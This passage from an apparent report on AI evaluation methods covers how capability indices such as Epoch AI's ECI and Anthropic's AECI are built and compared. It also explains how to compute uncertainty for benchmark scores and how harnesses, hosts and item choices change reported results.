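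The scale has no natural zero or unit. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those two. Epoch AI also estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, so new results can change the value of a model that nobody has retested, according to its *FAQ*. An index value is meaningful only in comparison with other models' values on the same version of the scale. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of a model's time horizon as measured by METR. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours.

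Epoch AI publishes its index as a table. In the data for its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Gemini 3 Pro has a score of 153.99, with an interval from 151.54 to 158.38, and other columns give its release date and the versions tested. Epoch AI used such data to argue that the best score had grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Anyone who doubts this can fit a different line to the data.

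### The AECI as a plot

Anthropic introduced its own version of the index, the AECI, in the Mythos Preview card. Anthropic combined Epoch AI's public data with its own results, for a total of about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, so outsiders can apply the same method to public scores but cannot recompute Anthropic's values. Few models and benchmarks appear in both sets of results, and Anthropic warns against comparing AECI values directly with Epoch AI's.

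The April card showed the values as dots on a plot. A statistical consultant who had worked with both METR and Epoch AI wanted to use them, and had to extract them from the image first. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, the resulting post, calls the plot "pretty but hard to read". The consultant matched the extracted values with METR's published time horizons and fitted

ln(time horizon) = a + b × AECI

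where a and b are constants. For the 50% time horizon, the fit had an R² above 0.99, which means that the line accounted for more than 99% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. This is less impressive than it sounds. Both quantities rose steadily from one model to the next, and two steadily rising series will nearly always fit each other well.

The consultant used this line to predict a 50% time horizon of 40.3 hours for Mythos Preview and 18.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.7. METR could not have confirmed the first number, since the longest task in its test suite took 30 hours and very few took more than 16. The consultant therefore also predicted 80% time horizons of 5.5 hours for Mythos Preview and 2.6 hours for Opus 4.7, which are shorter because the model has to succeed four times out of five.

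### What changed outside the pixels

The AECI plot in the Opus 4.8 card, released on May 28, showed slightly different values for all the older models. The consultant had Claude extract the values again, then repeated the fit. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* gives the new predictions, which were lower for both earlier models.

| Model | 50% horizon, first fit | 50% horizon, second fit | 80% horizon, first fit | 80% horizon, second fit |
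|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 40.3 hours | 33.8 hours | 5.5 hours | 4.6 hours |
| Opus 4.7 | 18.8 hours | 15.4 hours | 2.6 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 20.0 hours | – | 2.8 hours |

Neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 had changed. Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 index points double the time horizon helps test whether misreading the plot could explain the drop in predicted time horizons. Under that rule, an error of about 1.3 points would lower a prediction from 40.3 to 33.8 hours, and an error of about 1.4 points would lower one from 18.8 to 15.4 hours. If the plot's vertical axis were 400 pixels long and covered 60 index points, each pixel would be worth 0.15 points, so these errors would be between eight and ten pixels. A one-pixel error would change the 40.3-hour prediction by less than an hour.

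AI models read crowded plots poorly and might misplace a point by eight pixels, which people who click carefully seldom do. Part of the drop could therefore be Claude's error in reading the charts. Nobody outside Anthropic can separate that error from a real change in the index with only two images.

The consultant had another explanation, based on Anthropic's statement in the Opus 4.8 card that it had used 11 evaluations for that model's estimate, compared with 25 at earlier launches. The consultant took this to mean that every value on the new plot rested on the smaller set. It could also mean that only Opus 4.8 had so few, and that the older values moved because Anthropic refits all the models together each time. The September card for Claude Mythos 5.1 supports the second reading, because it gives a separate count for each model: 46 evaluations for Mythos 5.1, 64 for Claude Opus 5 and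 97 for Claude Mythos 5. A list of the evaluations used for each point would have settled the question.

Anthropic had also made a mistake with the scale. Two different models are called Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one from June 2024 and an upgraded one from October 2024. Epoch AI sets the June model at 130, but in the Mythos Preview card Anthropic accidentally set the October model at 130. It corrected this in the card for Opus 4.7. The mistake does little harm to a forecast made from a single plot, because if every value is too low by the same amount, the fit produces a different constant a and the same predictions. It matters more when someone combines values from two cards. Later figures from Anthropic put the two Sonnets 2.9 points apart. By the five-point rule, an error of that size would throw off a predicted time horizon by about half, and a reader couldn't detect it by measuring the chart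 more carefully.

The largest gap between forecast and measurement may have arisen because the two referred to different versions of the model. METR tested Mythos Preview and found an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, far below the predicted 5.5 hours. Some readers concluded that the model was a smaller advance than they had expected. But METR had tested an early version from February or March, while Anthropic's dot represented the version it launched on April 7. The consultant noted that the UK's AI Security Institute had found a substantial gap between the two versions on some cybersecurity tests. A similar gap in software engineering is therefore plausible, but it is still a guess because METR had not measured the launch version. A misreading of the plot would have had to be off by about 4 index points, or 27 pixels on the 400-pixel axis, to produce the same shortfall.

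### The slope ratio

Anthropic uses the index to compare models and to look for acceleration. Under its safety policy, a model crosses one of the danger thresholds if AI progress speeds up dramatically for reasons that probably involve AI doing the research. To check for this, Anthropic plots the AECI against time and fits a line in two pieces, split at an earlier model called the breakpoint. The slope ratio is the slope of the later piece divided by the slope of the earlier one, so a ratio of 2 means the index has been rising twice as fast since the breakpoint.

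In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic reported a slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on which of the three previous models was the breakpoint. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a web page of notes on the card, lists the slopes used to calculate each ratio.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points per year) | Later slope (points per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
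| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Two of the breakpoints suggest that progress roughly doubled in speed, and the third that it more than quadrupled. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so a small error in the last value has a large effect on the slope.

Suppose the later piece covers two months and the index value at its end is 0.5 points too high. Over a sixth of a year, that error makes the slope too high by 0.5 ÷ (1/6), or 3 points per year. Anthropic put the historical slope at about 13.6 points per year in its card for Opus 4.7, so the error would add 3/13.6, or about 0.22, to the slope ratio. If the later piece covered a full year, the same error would add only about 0.04.

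A careful reader could probably read the index value off the plot to within 0.5 points. The uncertainty in the index itself is much larger. Anthropic's September interval for Mythos 5.1 runs from 3.8 points below the estimate to 7.0 points above it. Anthropic also called the error bars for Mythos Preview "quite large", because most of the benchmarks in its data were too easy for the model and it was near the flat top of their curves. At the historical rate, the index rises only about 2.3 points in two months, so an estimate that is 2.3 points too high can make steady progress over that period look twice as fast.

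Even those bars may be too short. Anthropic refitted the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and took the range that covered 95% of the results. Any two of these selections share most of their benchmarks, which limits how much the results can differ. If the index were a simple average of independent benchmark results, the bars would be about half as long as an ordinary 95% confidence interval. The real index is more complicated, so half is only a rough guide. The caption describes the procedure, but a reader who sees "95%" without considering the method will probably be too confident in the ranking.

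Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. It removed families of benchmarks and groups of models to test the effect on the ratio, and concluded that the upward bend remained but its size varied considerably. The choice of benchmarks can also change the ranking of models on the public index. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 166 on the general index and Claude Fable 5.1 scores 164. On a version that uses only software engineering benchmarks, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. A developer whose internal tests lean towards coding could get a different ranking from the same formula.

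Readers also cannot tell from the plot why the line bent. Anthropic attributed the rise to specific advances by human researchers, after interviewing the people involved. It called these interviews its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least substantiate in public, because the details of the advances were sensitive. By September it regarded the rise as a one-time event. The later models give that reading some support, but it depends on the same private data as the original ratio.

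### The December 2026 post

In late November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two line segments to the values, much as Anthropic had done with the AECI. Loss fell by about 0.022 per year until February 2026 and about seven times as fast after that, by about 0.156 per year. OpenAI had measured all 13 models on one fixed set of text from its own codebase. Outsiders cannot see that text, but adding a new model to the chart does not change the older values, whereas with the AECI it does.

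Pachocki proposed that AI companies use loss to set limits on their own development. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on December 4 with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's loss curve and compared loss with the AECI. The fullest list of values is in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1, in March 2023, to 0.237 for Claude Fable 5.2. The charts also include three unreleased models. The latest, from November, has a loss of 0.225 and an AECI of 186.3, compared with 179.4 for Fable 5.2.

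Kaplan's main argument against a limit based on loss relies on the index. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904, but AECI values of 127, 142.5 and 149. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but an AECI of only 137. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. These gaps are so wide that moderate errors in the index would not affect the argument. The comparison between the two companies' latest models is weaker, because OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, just 3 points below Fable 5.2, and Anthropic tested Claude models in their best internal configurations but OpenAI's models in their public ones.

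*Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) describes the release as an essay and charts, with no code. Readers got a value for each model, a clear improvement on the unlabelled dots of April. But they cannot recompute an AECI value, because most of the benchmarks behind it are internal, and they cannot test the three unreleased models.

The new values are also hard to reconcile with the old ones. In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 an AECI of 161.98, with an interval whose upper end was 169.00. In December, Fable 5.1, which has the same weights, scored 174.6, which is 12.6 points higher and well above that interval. The model's predecessor rose by about 10 points, from 159.46 to 169.9, and also ended above its interval. Yet Anthropic had written in September that such shifts between versions of the index were "well within" its error bars. Fable 5.1 scores 164 on Epoch AI's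 public index, which uses a separate scale.

One possible cause is a change in the scale's unit. The June 2024 Sonnet is at 130 in both versions, and its distance from the two newer models grew by similar proportions, 39% and 35%. New and harder benchmarks could produce a similar pattern, and readers cannot tell from the values alone which was the cause.

An outsider who did not notice the change could make the advance look more than three times as large as it was, even after reading both charts perfectly. The rise from the September value for Mythos 5.1 to the December value for Fable 5.2 is 17.4 points. On the December scale alone, the rise from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is 4.8 points.

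According to Faisal, Kaplan wants a measure such as the Epoch index to be part of any agreement between companies on how fast to develop AI. Suppose the companies had agreed in September to pause at an AECI of 170. Mythos 5.1 would have been 8 points below the limit then, but the same weights would have been almost 5 points above it by December.

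## How much uncertainty does a score carry, and what must be published to compute it?

Even if the scale stayed the same, a model's score would change slightly if the developer ran the test again or wrote new items. New items might suit the model better or worse, and most models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. The grader also makes mistakes, whether it is a program, a person or another AI model. Some items are related, such as five questions about the same passage. A model that misreads the passage may get all five wrong, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated questions.

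Which of these sources of uncertainty matter depends on the claim. Model B in the earlier example always solves the same 50 of 100 items, so its 50% score on those items has no uncertainty. Its standard error of 5 points applies only when the 50% is used as an estimate for other items of the same kind. Capability claims are nearly always about the kind of item rather than the particular 100, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a statistical guide from Anthropic, treats the items as a random sample from a much larger, unseen pool.

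Benchmark items are often not a random sample, and a standard error does not account for bias in how they were chosen. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced benchmarks for language models and found that only 17.1% of the benchmarks used random sampling even in part.

### The standard error of an average

Let sᵢ be the score on item i, s̄ the average and n the number of items. Miller's basic formula is

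SE = √( Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

If every item is scored either right or wrong, this is practically the same as √(s̄(1 − s̄)/n), the formula used earlier for the chemistry test. A score of 80% on 500 items has a standard error of 1.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from 76.5% to 83.5%. For this kind of test, a reader who knows the score and the number of independent items can calculate the standard error without help from the developer.

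When items can earn partial credit, readers can't calculate the standard error from the average score and the number of items alone. If a model earned exactly half marks on every one of 500 items, its scores wouldn't vary and the standard error would be zero, but the formula for right-or-wrong items would give 2.2 points. According to Miller, Meta used that formula for partial-credit scores in its report on the Llama 3 models, which made some of its intervals too wide. Its intervals for reading comprehension were probably too narrow, because Meta treated questions about the same passage as independent.

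### Related items

Statisticians call a group of related items a cluster. To allow for clusters, add up the deviations sᵢ − s̄ within each cluster and call the total T. Then

SE = √( ΣT² ) / n

where the sum runs over all clusters. If the items in a cluster are unrelated, their deviations tend to cancel, and the result is close to the ordinary standard error. If they rise and fall together, the totals are large.

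Suppose the 500 items are 100 passages with five questions each, and the model gets all five right on 80 passages and all five wrong on the other 20. Each item deviates from the mean by +0.2 or −0.8, so T, the sum of the deviations in a cluster, is +1 for 80 clusters and −4 for 20. The squares of T add up to 400, and the standard error is √400/500, or 4 points, compared with 1.8 if all 500 items were independent. A test with 100 independent items and the same score would also have a standard error of 4 points.

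Real tests fall in between. Using results from Anthropic's models, Miller found that clustering raised the standard error by only 10% on one reading test, RACE-H, but roughly tripled it on another, DROP. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. With the standard error tripled, those questions provide about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how shared templates affect a score's uncertainty by drawing sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, a collection of school mathematics problems in which each template produces many variants. The score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw to the next when the 100 problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from 10. Intervals calculated without accounting for the templates were equally wide in both cases, so with 10 templates the nominal 95%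 interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

A standard rule predicts how much the standard error grows when each cluster has m items with correlation ρ between them:

SE with clusters / SE without clusters = √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Qiu estimated a ρ of 0.74 for the templates. With ten variants per template, the rule gives a 2.8-fold increase. The measured increase was somewhat larger, at 3.5-fold, mainly because the rule ignores that the pool of templates was small. In SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing test OpenAI used for GPT-5, the tasks come from 12 software projects, and the corresponding ρ was only about 0.04. Taking 40 tasks from two projects instead of at random raised the typical variation from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so the 40 tasks gave only about as much precision as 26 random ones.

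Readers can apply the cluster formula only if they know which items belong to the same cluster, and it fails when there are very few clusters. A similar method, which repeatedly resamples whole clusters, produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates and 53% of the time with two software projects. With one project, the intervals never contained the true score, because one project provides no evidence of how much projects differ. Qiu got much better results by taking the value of ρ from earlier tests.

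The Firefox test of Claude Mythos Preview is an extreme case of clustering. Almost every success relied on the same two bugs, so neither the 250 attempts nor the 50 crash categories would be a sensible sample size for judging how well the model would do on another browser. When nobody has labelled the clusters in advance, Llewellyn and Gray propose inferring them from how similar the prompts are, in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*. An outsider could do this only with the prompts or the similarity data.

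### Comparing two models

Suppose an older model scores 80% and a newer one 83% on the same 500 items. If the scores came from two independent samples of items, the standard error of the gap would be

SE = √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

where SE₁ and SE₂ are the standard errors of the two scores, here 1.79 and 1.68 points. The result is 2.45 points, so the gap of 3 points is 1.2 standard errors. By convention, researchers call a gap statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors.

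But both models took the same test, and Miller recommends using that. For each item, subtract the older model's score from the newer one's and call the difference dᵢ. The average difference, d̄, is still 3 points, and its standard error is

SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

If both models solve an item, or both fail it, their scores on that item differ by zero. Variation in difficulty that affects both models equally therefore drops out, and the uncertainty in the overall score difference depends mainly on how many items they disagree on. If the newer model alone solves 35 items and the older model alone solves 20, the newer model is 15 items ahead and they disagree on 55. If the counts are 60 and 45, the newer model is still 15 ahead, but they disagree on 105.

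| How the results compare | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated as independent samples | 2.5 points | 1.2 | −1.8 to 7.8 points |
| 55 disagreements (35 against 20) | 1.5 points | 2.0 | 0.1 to 5.9 points |
| 105 disagreements (60 against 45) | 2.0 points | 1.5 | −1.0 to 7.0 points |

A chart would show the same two bars, at 80% and 83%, in all three cases. With those scores, there could be anywhere from 15 disagreements, which would make the gap 3.9 standard errors, to 185, which would make it 1.1. A reader can't tell from the chart whether the newer model's lead is solid or could easily be luck.

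Separate error bars for each score also don't settle whether the models differ. The older model's interval is 76.5% to 83.5%, and the newer model's is 79.7% to 86.3%. These intervals overlap, yet the gap between the scores is 2.0 standard errors when the models disagree on 55 questions. *Don't Pass@k* (2025), a proposal for Bayesian evaluation, recommends declaring a difference only when the intervals do not overlap. This rule is cautious but would miss many real differences between models that took the same test.

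A developer could publish the correlation between the two models' item scores instead of the item-level results. In this example, the correlation is 0.64 when the models disagree on 55 items and 0.31 when they disagree on 105. Miller gives a formula for calculating the paired standard error from only this correlation and the two separate standard errors. But the developer then chooses which pairs of models to report. Comparing an OpenAI model with an Anthropic model item by item requires results from both companies, with matching item labels. If the items are clustered, the comparison also requires the cluster formula, with dᵢ − d̄ in place of sᵢ − s̄.

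Developers can use the same arithmetic before they run a test to work out how small a gap it can reliably detect. At the usual 5% significance level, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 2.8 standard errors. With 500 items and the 55 disagreements above, that is 4.1 points. Miller calculates that under plausible assumptions, a test needs 969 independent items to detect a 3-point gap this reliably.

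### Tests with few items

All these formulas assume that the average of many independent results follows a bell curve, which the central limit theorem guarantees only for large samples. Many tests of advanced capabilities have a few dozen items or fewer because each one takes experts a long time to write. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated thousands of test results with known success rates and checked how often each type of interval contained the true rate. The usual 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer.

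In the DNA-screening test described earlier, Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded on 1 of 10 pathogens. If we treat the 10 as a random sample, the usual formula gives an interval from −9% to 29%, which includes impossible negative success rates. If the model had failed on all 10, the formula would have given a standard error of zero, wrongly implying certainty that the model could never succeed. This flaw is serious for claims that a model has not reached a danger threshold, because those claims often depend on very low scores.

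Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements. The Wilson interval, with p for the observed success rate and z = 1.96, is

( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

The 95% Wilson interval runs from 2% to 40% for 1 success in 10, and from 0% to 28% for 0 in 10. An alternative is a Bayesian credible interval, which contains the true value with a stated probability, given the data and some starting assumptions. If every success rate is assumed equally likely before the test, the probabilities after it follow a beta distribution with parameters 1 + successes and 1 + failures. For 1 success in 10, the 95% credible interval is 2% to 41%, almost the same as the Wilson interval.

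Miller instead advises using the central limit theorem, but the practical difference is small. For a score of 80% on 500 items, Wilson's interval is 76.3% to 83.3%, only 0.2 points lower at each end than the interval from the central limit theorem. Wilson's interval is just as easy to compute and much better on short tests, so developers have little reason not to use it for every right-or-wrong test with independent items.

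Uncertainty is harder to estimate for clusters and paired comparisons when the test is small. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, even the cluster formula gave intervals that were too narrow, and only a Bayesian model that included the clusters worked at every sample size. Paired comparisons gave a similar result. The 55 disagreements above are also a modest sample. By an exact calculation, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 20 would occur about 6% of the time if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either model, so the gap just misses the conventional 5% cut-off.

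Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a more general tool for such data, *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). It treats test results as nested, with attempts inside items, items inside subject areas, and subject areas inside broader domains, and fits all the levels together. If a model has only 15 results on one reasoning test, the software also uses its scores on related reasoning tests, which moves the estimate of its ability on that test part of the way towards those scores. This method, called partial pooling, can give stable estimates with fewer than 20 results per test, but it assumes that the tests are related.

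*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* used the same software and found that methods that ignore the nesting can produce spurious differences between models. Resampling whole clusters accounted for the nesting, but its estimates changed substantially with the amount of data. Its estimates of how much reasoning affects performance were four times as sensitive to the amount of data as the hierarchical model's.

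Near a danger threshold, the probability that a model's true success rate exceeds the threshold is also more useful than a bare score. Luettgau and colleagues ask whether a company that sets a threshold at 25% should treat 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky. A Bayesian analysis can estimate the probability that the true rate is above 25%. Outsiders cannot recompute that probability from a short formula, so they need the results, the code and the starting assumptions, called priors, which can greatly affect the estimate when there are few items.

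### Repeated runs

Repeating the test reduces the part of the uncertainty that comes from the model's varying answers. If V is the variance between items in the model's true success rate, W is the average variance between attempts at the same item, and K is the number of attempts, then

SE² = (V + W/K) / n

More attempts per item shrink W/K but don't change V. In Miller's example, the true success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Going from one attempt to four cuts the standard error by 29%. Unlimited attempts would cut it by only 42%, and any further reduction would require more items.

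When a model attempts each item several times, the correct method is to average the attempts at each item and compute the standard error from those averages. Counting every attempt as a separate item can make the standard error too small. With four attempts at each of 100 items, the right-or-wrong formula with n = 400 would give Models A and B the same standard error, 2.5 points, which is half the true value for Model B.

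Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, to make the answers vary less. At zero temperature, a model with a 60% chance of answering a question correctly might get it right every time, while one with a 40% chance would always fail. The answers no longer vary, but the items differ more from each other. In Miller's example V triples, and the average score can also change.

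### Stopping early

Repeated runs can be expensive, so testers may want to stop once they have enough data, but some stopping rules distort the score. Suppose a tester repeats a difficult task until the model succeeds once, then reports one success divided by the number of attempts. If the true success rate is 10%, the reported rate will average about 26%, because an early lucky success ends the test. Repeatedly checking a comparison causes a similar problem. If a developer compares two equally good models at five evenly spaced points during testing and stops as soon as the gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the chance of a false positive is about 14% instead of 5%.

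In August 2026, AISI released optstop, a tool with safer stopping rules. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool stops collecting results when the credible interval is narrow enough or when further runs no longer change it. Neither rule depends on whether the score is high or low. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single rare success may be the most important result of a danger test. In AISI's trials, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the score estimates. Pilditch notes in *Knowing When to Stop* that these savings came from an illustrative design with 200 items and ten runs of each, and that a smaller test would save less.

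A card should still disclose such a rule. Items end up with different numbers of attempts, so a reader who averaged all the attempts would give too much weight to the items the tool sampled most. An interval can also stop changing while it is still wide, so readers need to know which rule ended the test. The tool also requires items in random order, because otherwise the early results might come mostly from easy ones. It logs every decision to stop and the reason, and a developer could publish that log with the results.

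### Errors in grading

More items and more runs don't correct a biased grader. Suppose a grader rejects 5% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones. A model that truly gets 80% right will score 0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 10%, or 78%. A model that gets 20% right will score 27%. This grader raises low scores, lowers high ones, and shrinks the gap between any two models by 15%. The standard error formula doesn't account for these grading errors because it treats every grade as correct.

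To correct the score, someone has to check a sample of answers by hand and measure the two error rates. If the grader rejects a share m of right answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones, then

true score = (reported score − f) / (1 − m − f)

The interval should also widen because the hand-checked sample gives only estimates of m and f. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes running statistics directly on an AI grader's raw scores as normal practice but far too risky, and provides software that corrects the intervals. AISI has released statistical models that estimate a model's performance and assess the grader at the same time. Either approach needs a set of trusted grades, and outsiders can repeat the correction only if the developer publishes both the trusted grades and the AI grader's grades.

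### METR's interval for Mythos Preview

Properly computed confidence intervals can be very wide when a model is close to the limit of what a test can measure. METR estimated that the early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Time horizons on software tasks doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025, according to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), so this 6.5-fold range covers well over a year of progress. For Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra gives an estimate of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours that contains the whole Mythos Preview interval.

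METR (2026) calculates these ranges by resampling its results. Its test suite had about 230 tasks in about 80 families of similar tasks, and each model attempted each task several times. METR repeatedly draws families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at those tasks, and refits the time-horizon curve to each new set of results. The interval covers the middle 95% of the resulting estimates and accounts for both related tasks and variation between attempts. It is wide for the best models because the suite has few long tasks and none over 30 hours. The upper end for Mythos Preview, 55 hours, therefore depends on extending the curve far beyond any task the model attempted.

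Even so, the interval leaves out some of the uncertainty. METR fits a curve that assumes success falls smoothly as tasks get longer, and the result is sensitive to failures on very easy tasks. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task under 15 minutes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9 because the curve became steeper, even though the changed results were strictly better. Using only the private tasks gave a horizon of about 7 hours. METR's task times are also uncertain. For tasks without human timings, 80% of its estimates are within a factor of about four of the true value. Still, METR found that the time horizon estimates generally stayed within the published intervals when it made reasonable changes to the method.

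Outsiders can test these choices because METR publishes its analysis code and raw data. On the same web page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that suite. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR released an update with much longer tasks in November 2026. Longer tasks should help until models can do most of those too.

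### The minimum to publish

Only 16.0% of the 445 papers reviewed by Bean and colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers conference papers up to 2024, so it doesn't measure how often system cards include these statistics. But its recommendations apply equally well to cards, which should report the sample size, explain why it is large enough, and give an uncertainty estimate for every main score.

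For a simple test, most of this fits on one line: "83.0%; 500 independent items, none excluded; one run each; 95% Wilson interval 79.5% to 86.0%, covering the choice of items." If the items are related, the line should also give the number of clusters. If the developer ran the test more than once, the line should give the number of runs and say whether a rule could end testing early. It should also state the type of interval and what it covers, because readers might otherwise mistake a standard error for a 95% interval, or assume that an interval based only on repeated runs also covers the choice of items. If the method is more complicated than a published formula, the developer should release the code and any priors.

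The item-level results should accompany that line, with one record per attempt that lists the grade, the item label, and the cluster label. Item labels must be the same for every model. A reader could then count the items on which the models that scored 80% and 83% received different grades, and could make the same comparison with a rival company's model if that company had published its own records.

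## Which details of method change a score?

Comparing two companies' results item by item makes sense only if both ran the test in much the same way. A tester makes dozens of decisions between choosing a model and reporting a score. Some can change the score by 20 points or more, while others have no measured effect.

### The model and how testers reach it

One product name can cover several versions of a model. AISI tested two versions of Claude Mythos Preview, and the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*).

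Safeguards can replace the model partway through a test, as when Claude Opus 4.8 answered for Claude Fable 5. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that the coding tool Claude Code recorded each switch in a separate log, not in the answer. Testers who used the API, the interface for other programs, got a refusal unless they turned on the fallback. They then had to choose between a "pure" score for Fable 5 alone and a "practical" score for what a customer would get. The two scores can differ widely in cybersecurity, as the results for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 showed.

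The hosting company and interface used to run a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI ran several open models on the same science questions through different hosting companies and found that every model's score varied by host. Some hosts cut answers short, and others returned errors when they were busy. One never received the reasoning-effort setting, so the model performed the same at low, medium and high effort. The developer MiniMax, cited by Epoch AI, reported that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a test of customer-service conversations, through MiniMax's own interface than through the standard one.

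### Items and prompt

Leaving out awkward items can shift a score by a few points, as GPT-5's launch showed. Choosing a subset can also change the ranking. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 systems on 642 programming tasks and reported separate results for the 51 hardest. On the full set, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 94.9% and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 93.2%. On the hard tasks, Gemini scored 58.8% and Sonnet 88.2%. The hard tasks were chosen partly because other models had failed them, which explains low scores but not why Gemini's fell so much further than Sonnet's.

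Stating which items a test used takes little space. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gives the number of problems (175) and their date range for the coding test LiveCodeBench in one sentence.

The wording of the prompt matters less than it used to, at least on simple tests. Epoch AI found that four popular software packages for running GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, use different instructions and three different default temperatures. When Epoch AI tried various prompts and temperatures on one of OpenAI's open models, the scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with no changes varied about as much. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI's own GPQA scores did not differ significantly from the developers' published scores for any of the top models it tested.

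### Tools and harness

In tests where the model works as an agent, taking many steps with tools, the harness controls what the model sees, what it can do and when it has to stop. How much this matters is disputed. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the harness often affects performance more than the choice of leading model. In one of its examples, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, while six leading models on the standard harness were only 4.9 points apart. In another, o4-mini's score on a smaller programming test changed by nearly 48 points.

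Most of the evidence on how harnesses affect scores comes from public leaderboards and rarely includes a repeat run with the same harness. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, included repeat runs when they tested seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent) on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Changing the harness typically altered the outcome on 13% of the 45 hardest tasks, and so did running the same harness again. On 445 tasks, with four of the models, they could show that eight of the twelve differences between harnesses were within 5 points.

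The exceptions were large and went in both directions. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind the other two harnesses with one Qwen model, apparently because it did not continue answers that had reached the output limit. With a DeepSeek model, it was 14 points ahead of mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks. A harness's effect on one model is therefore weak evidence of its effect on another.

Dan and colleagues also found that the harness usually mattered little. They ran three open models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks. Scores in the best and worst harness differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. Differences between models accounted for 2.7% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between harnesses for 0.3%. Most of the rest came from the tasks and from chance. Zhang and colleagues had written that finding more variation between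 models than between harnesses would count against their thesis. But they limited that thesis to models of similar strength, and most scores in this test were close to the maximum, which left little room for a harness to improve them.

The two sides conflict less than they seem to. Some large gaps in older comparisons arose because testers had connected harnesses badly to the test. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal connection and 73.4% with a full one. Weaker models also seem to depend more on their harness. *Harness-Bench* (2026), which tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 tasks, found this pattern on a lenient measure of success but not when only full credit counted as success.

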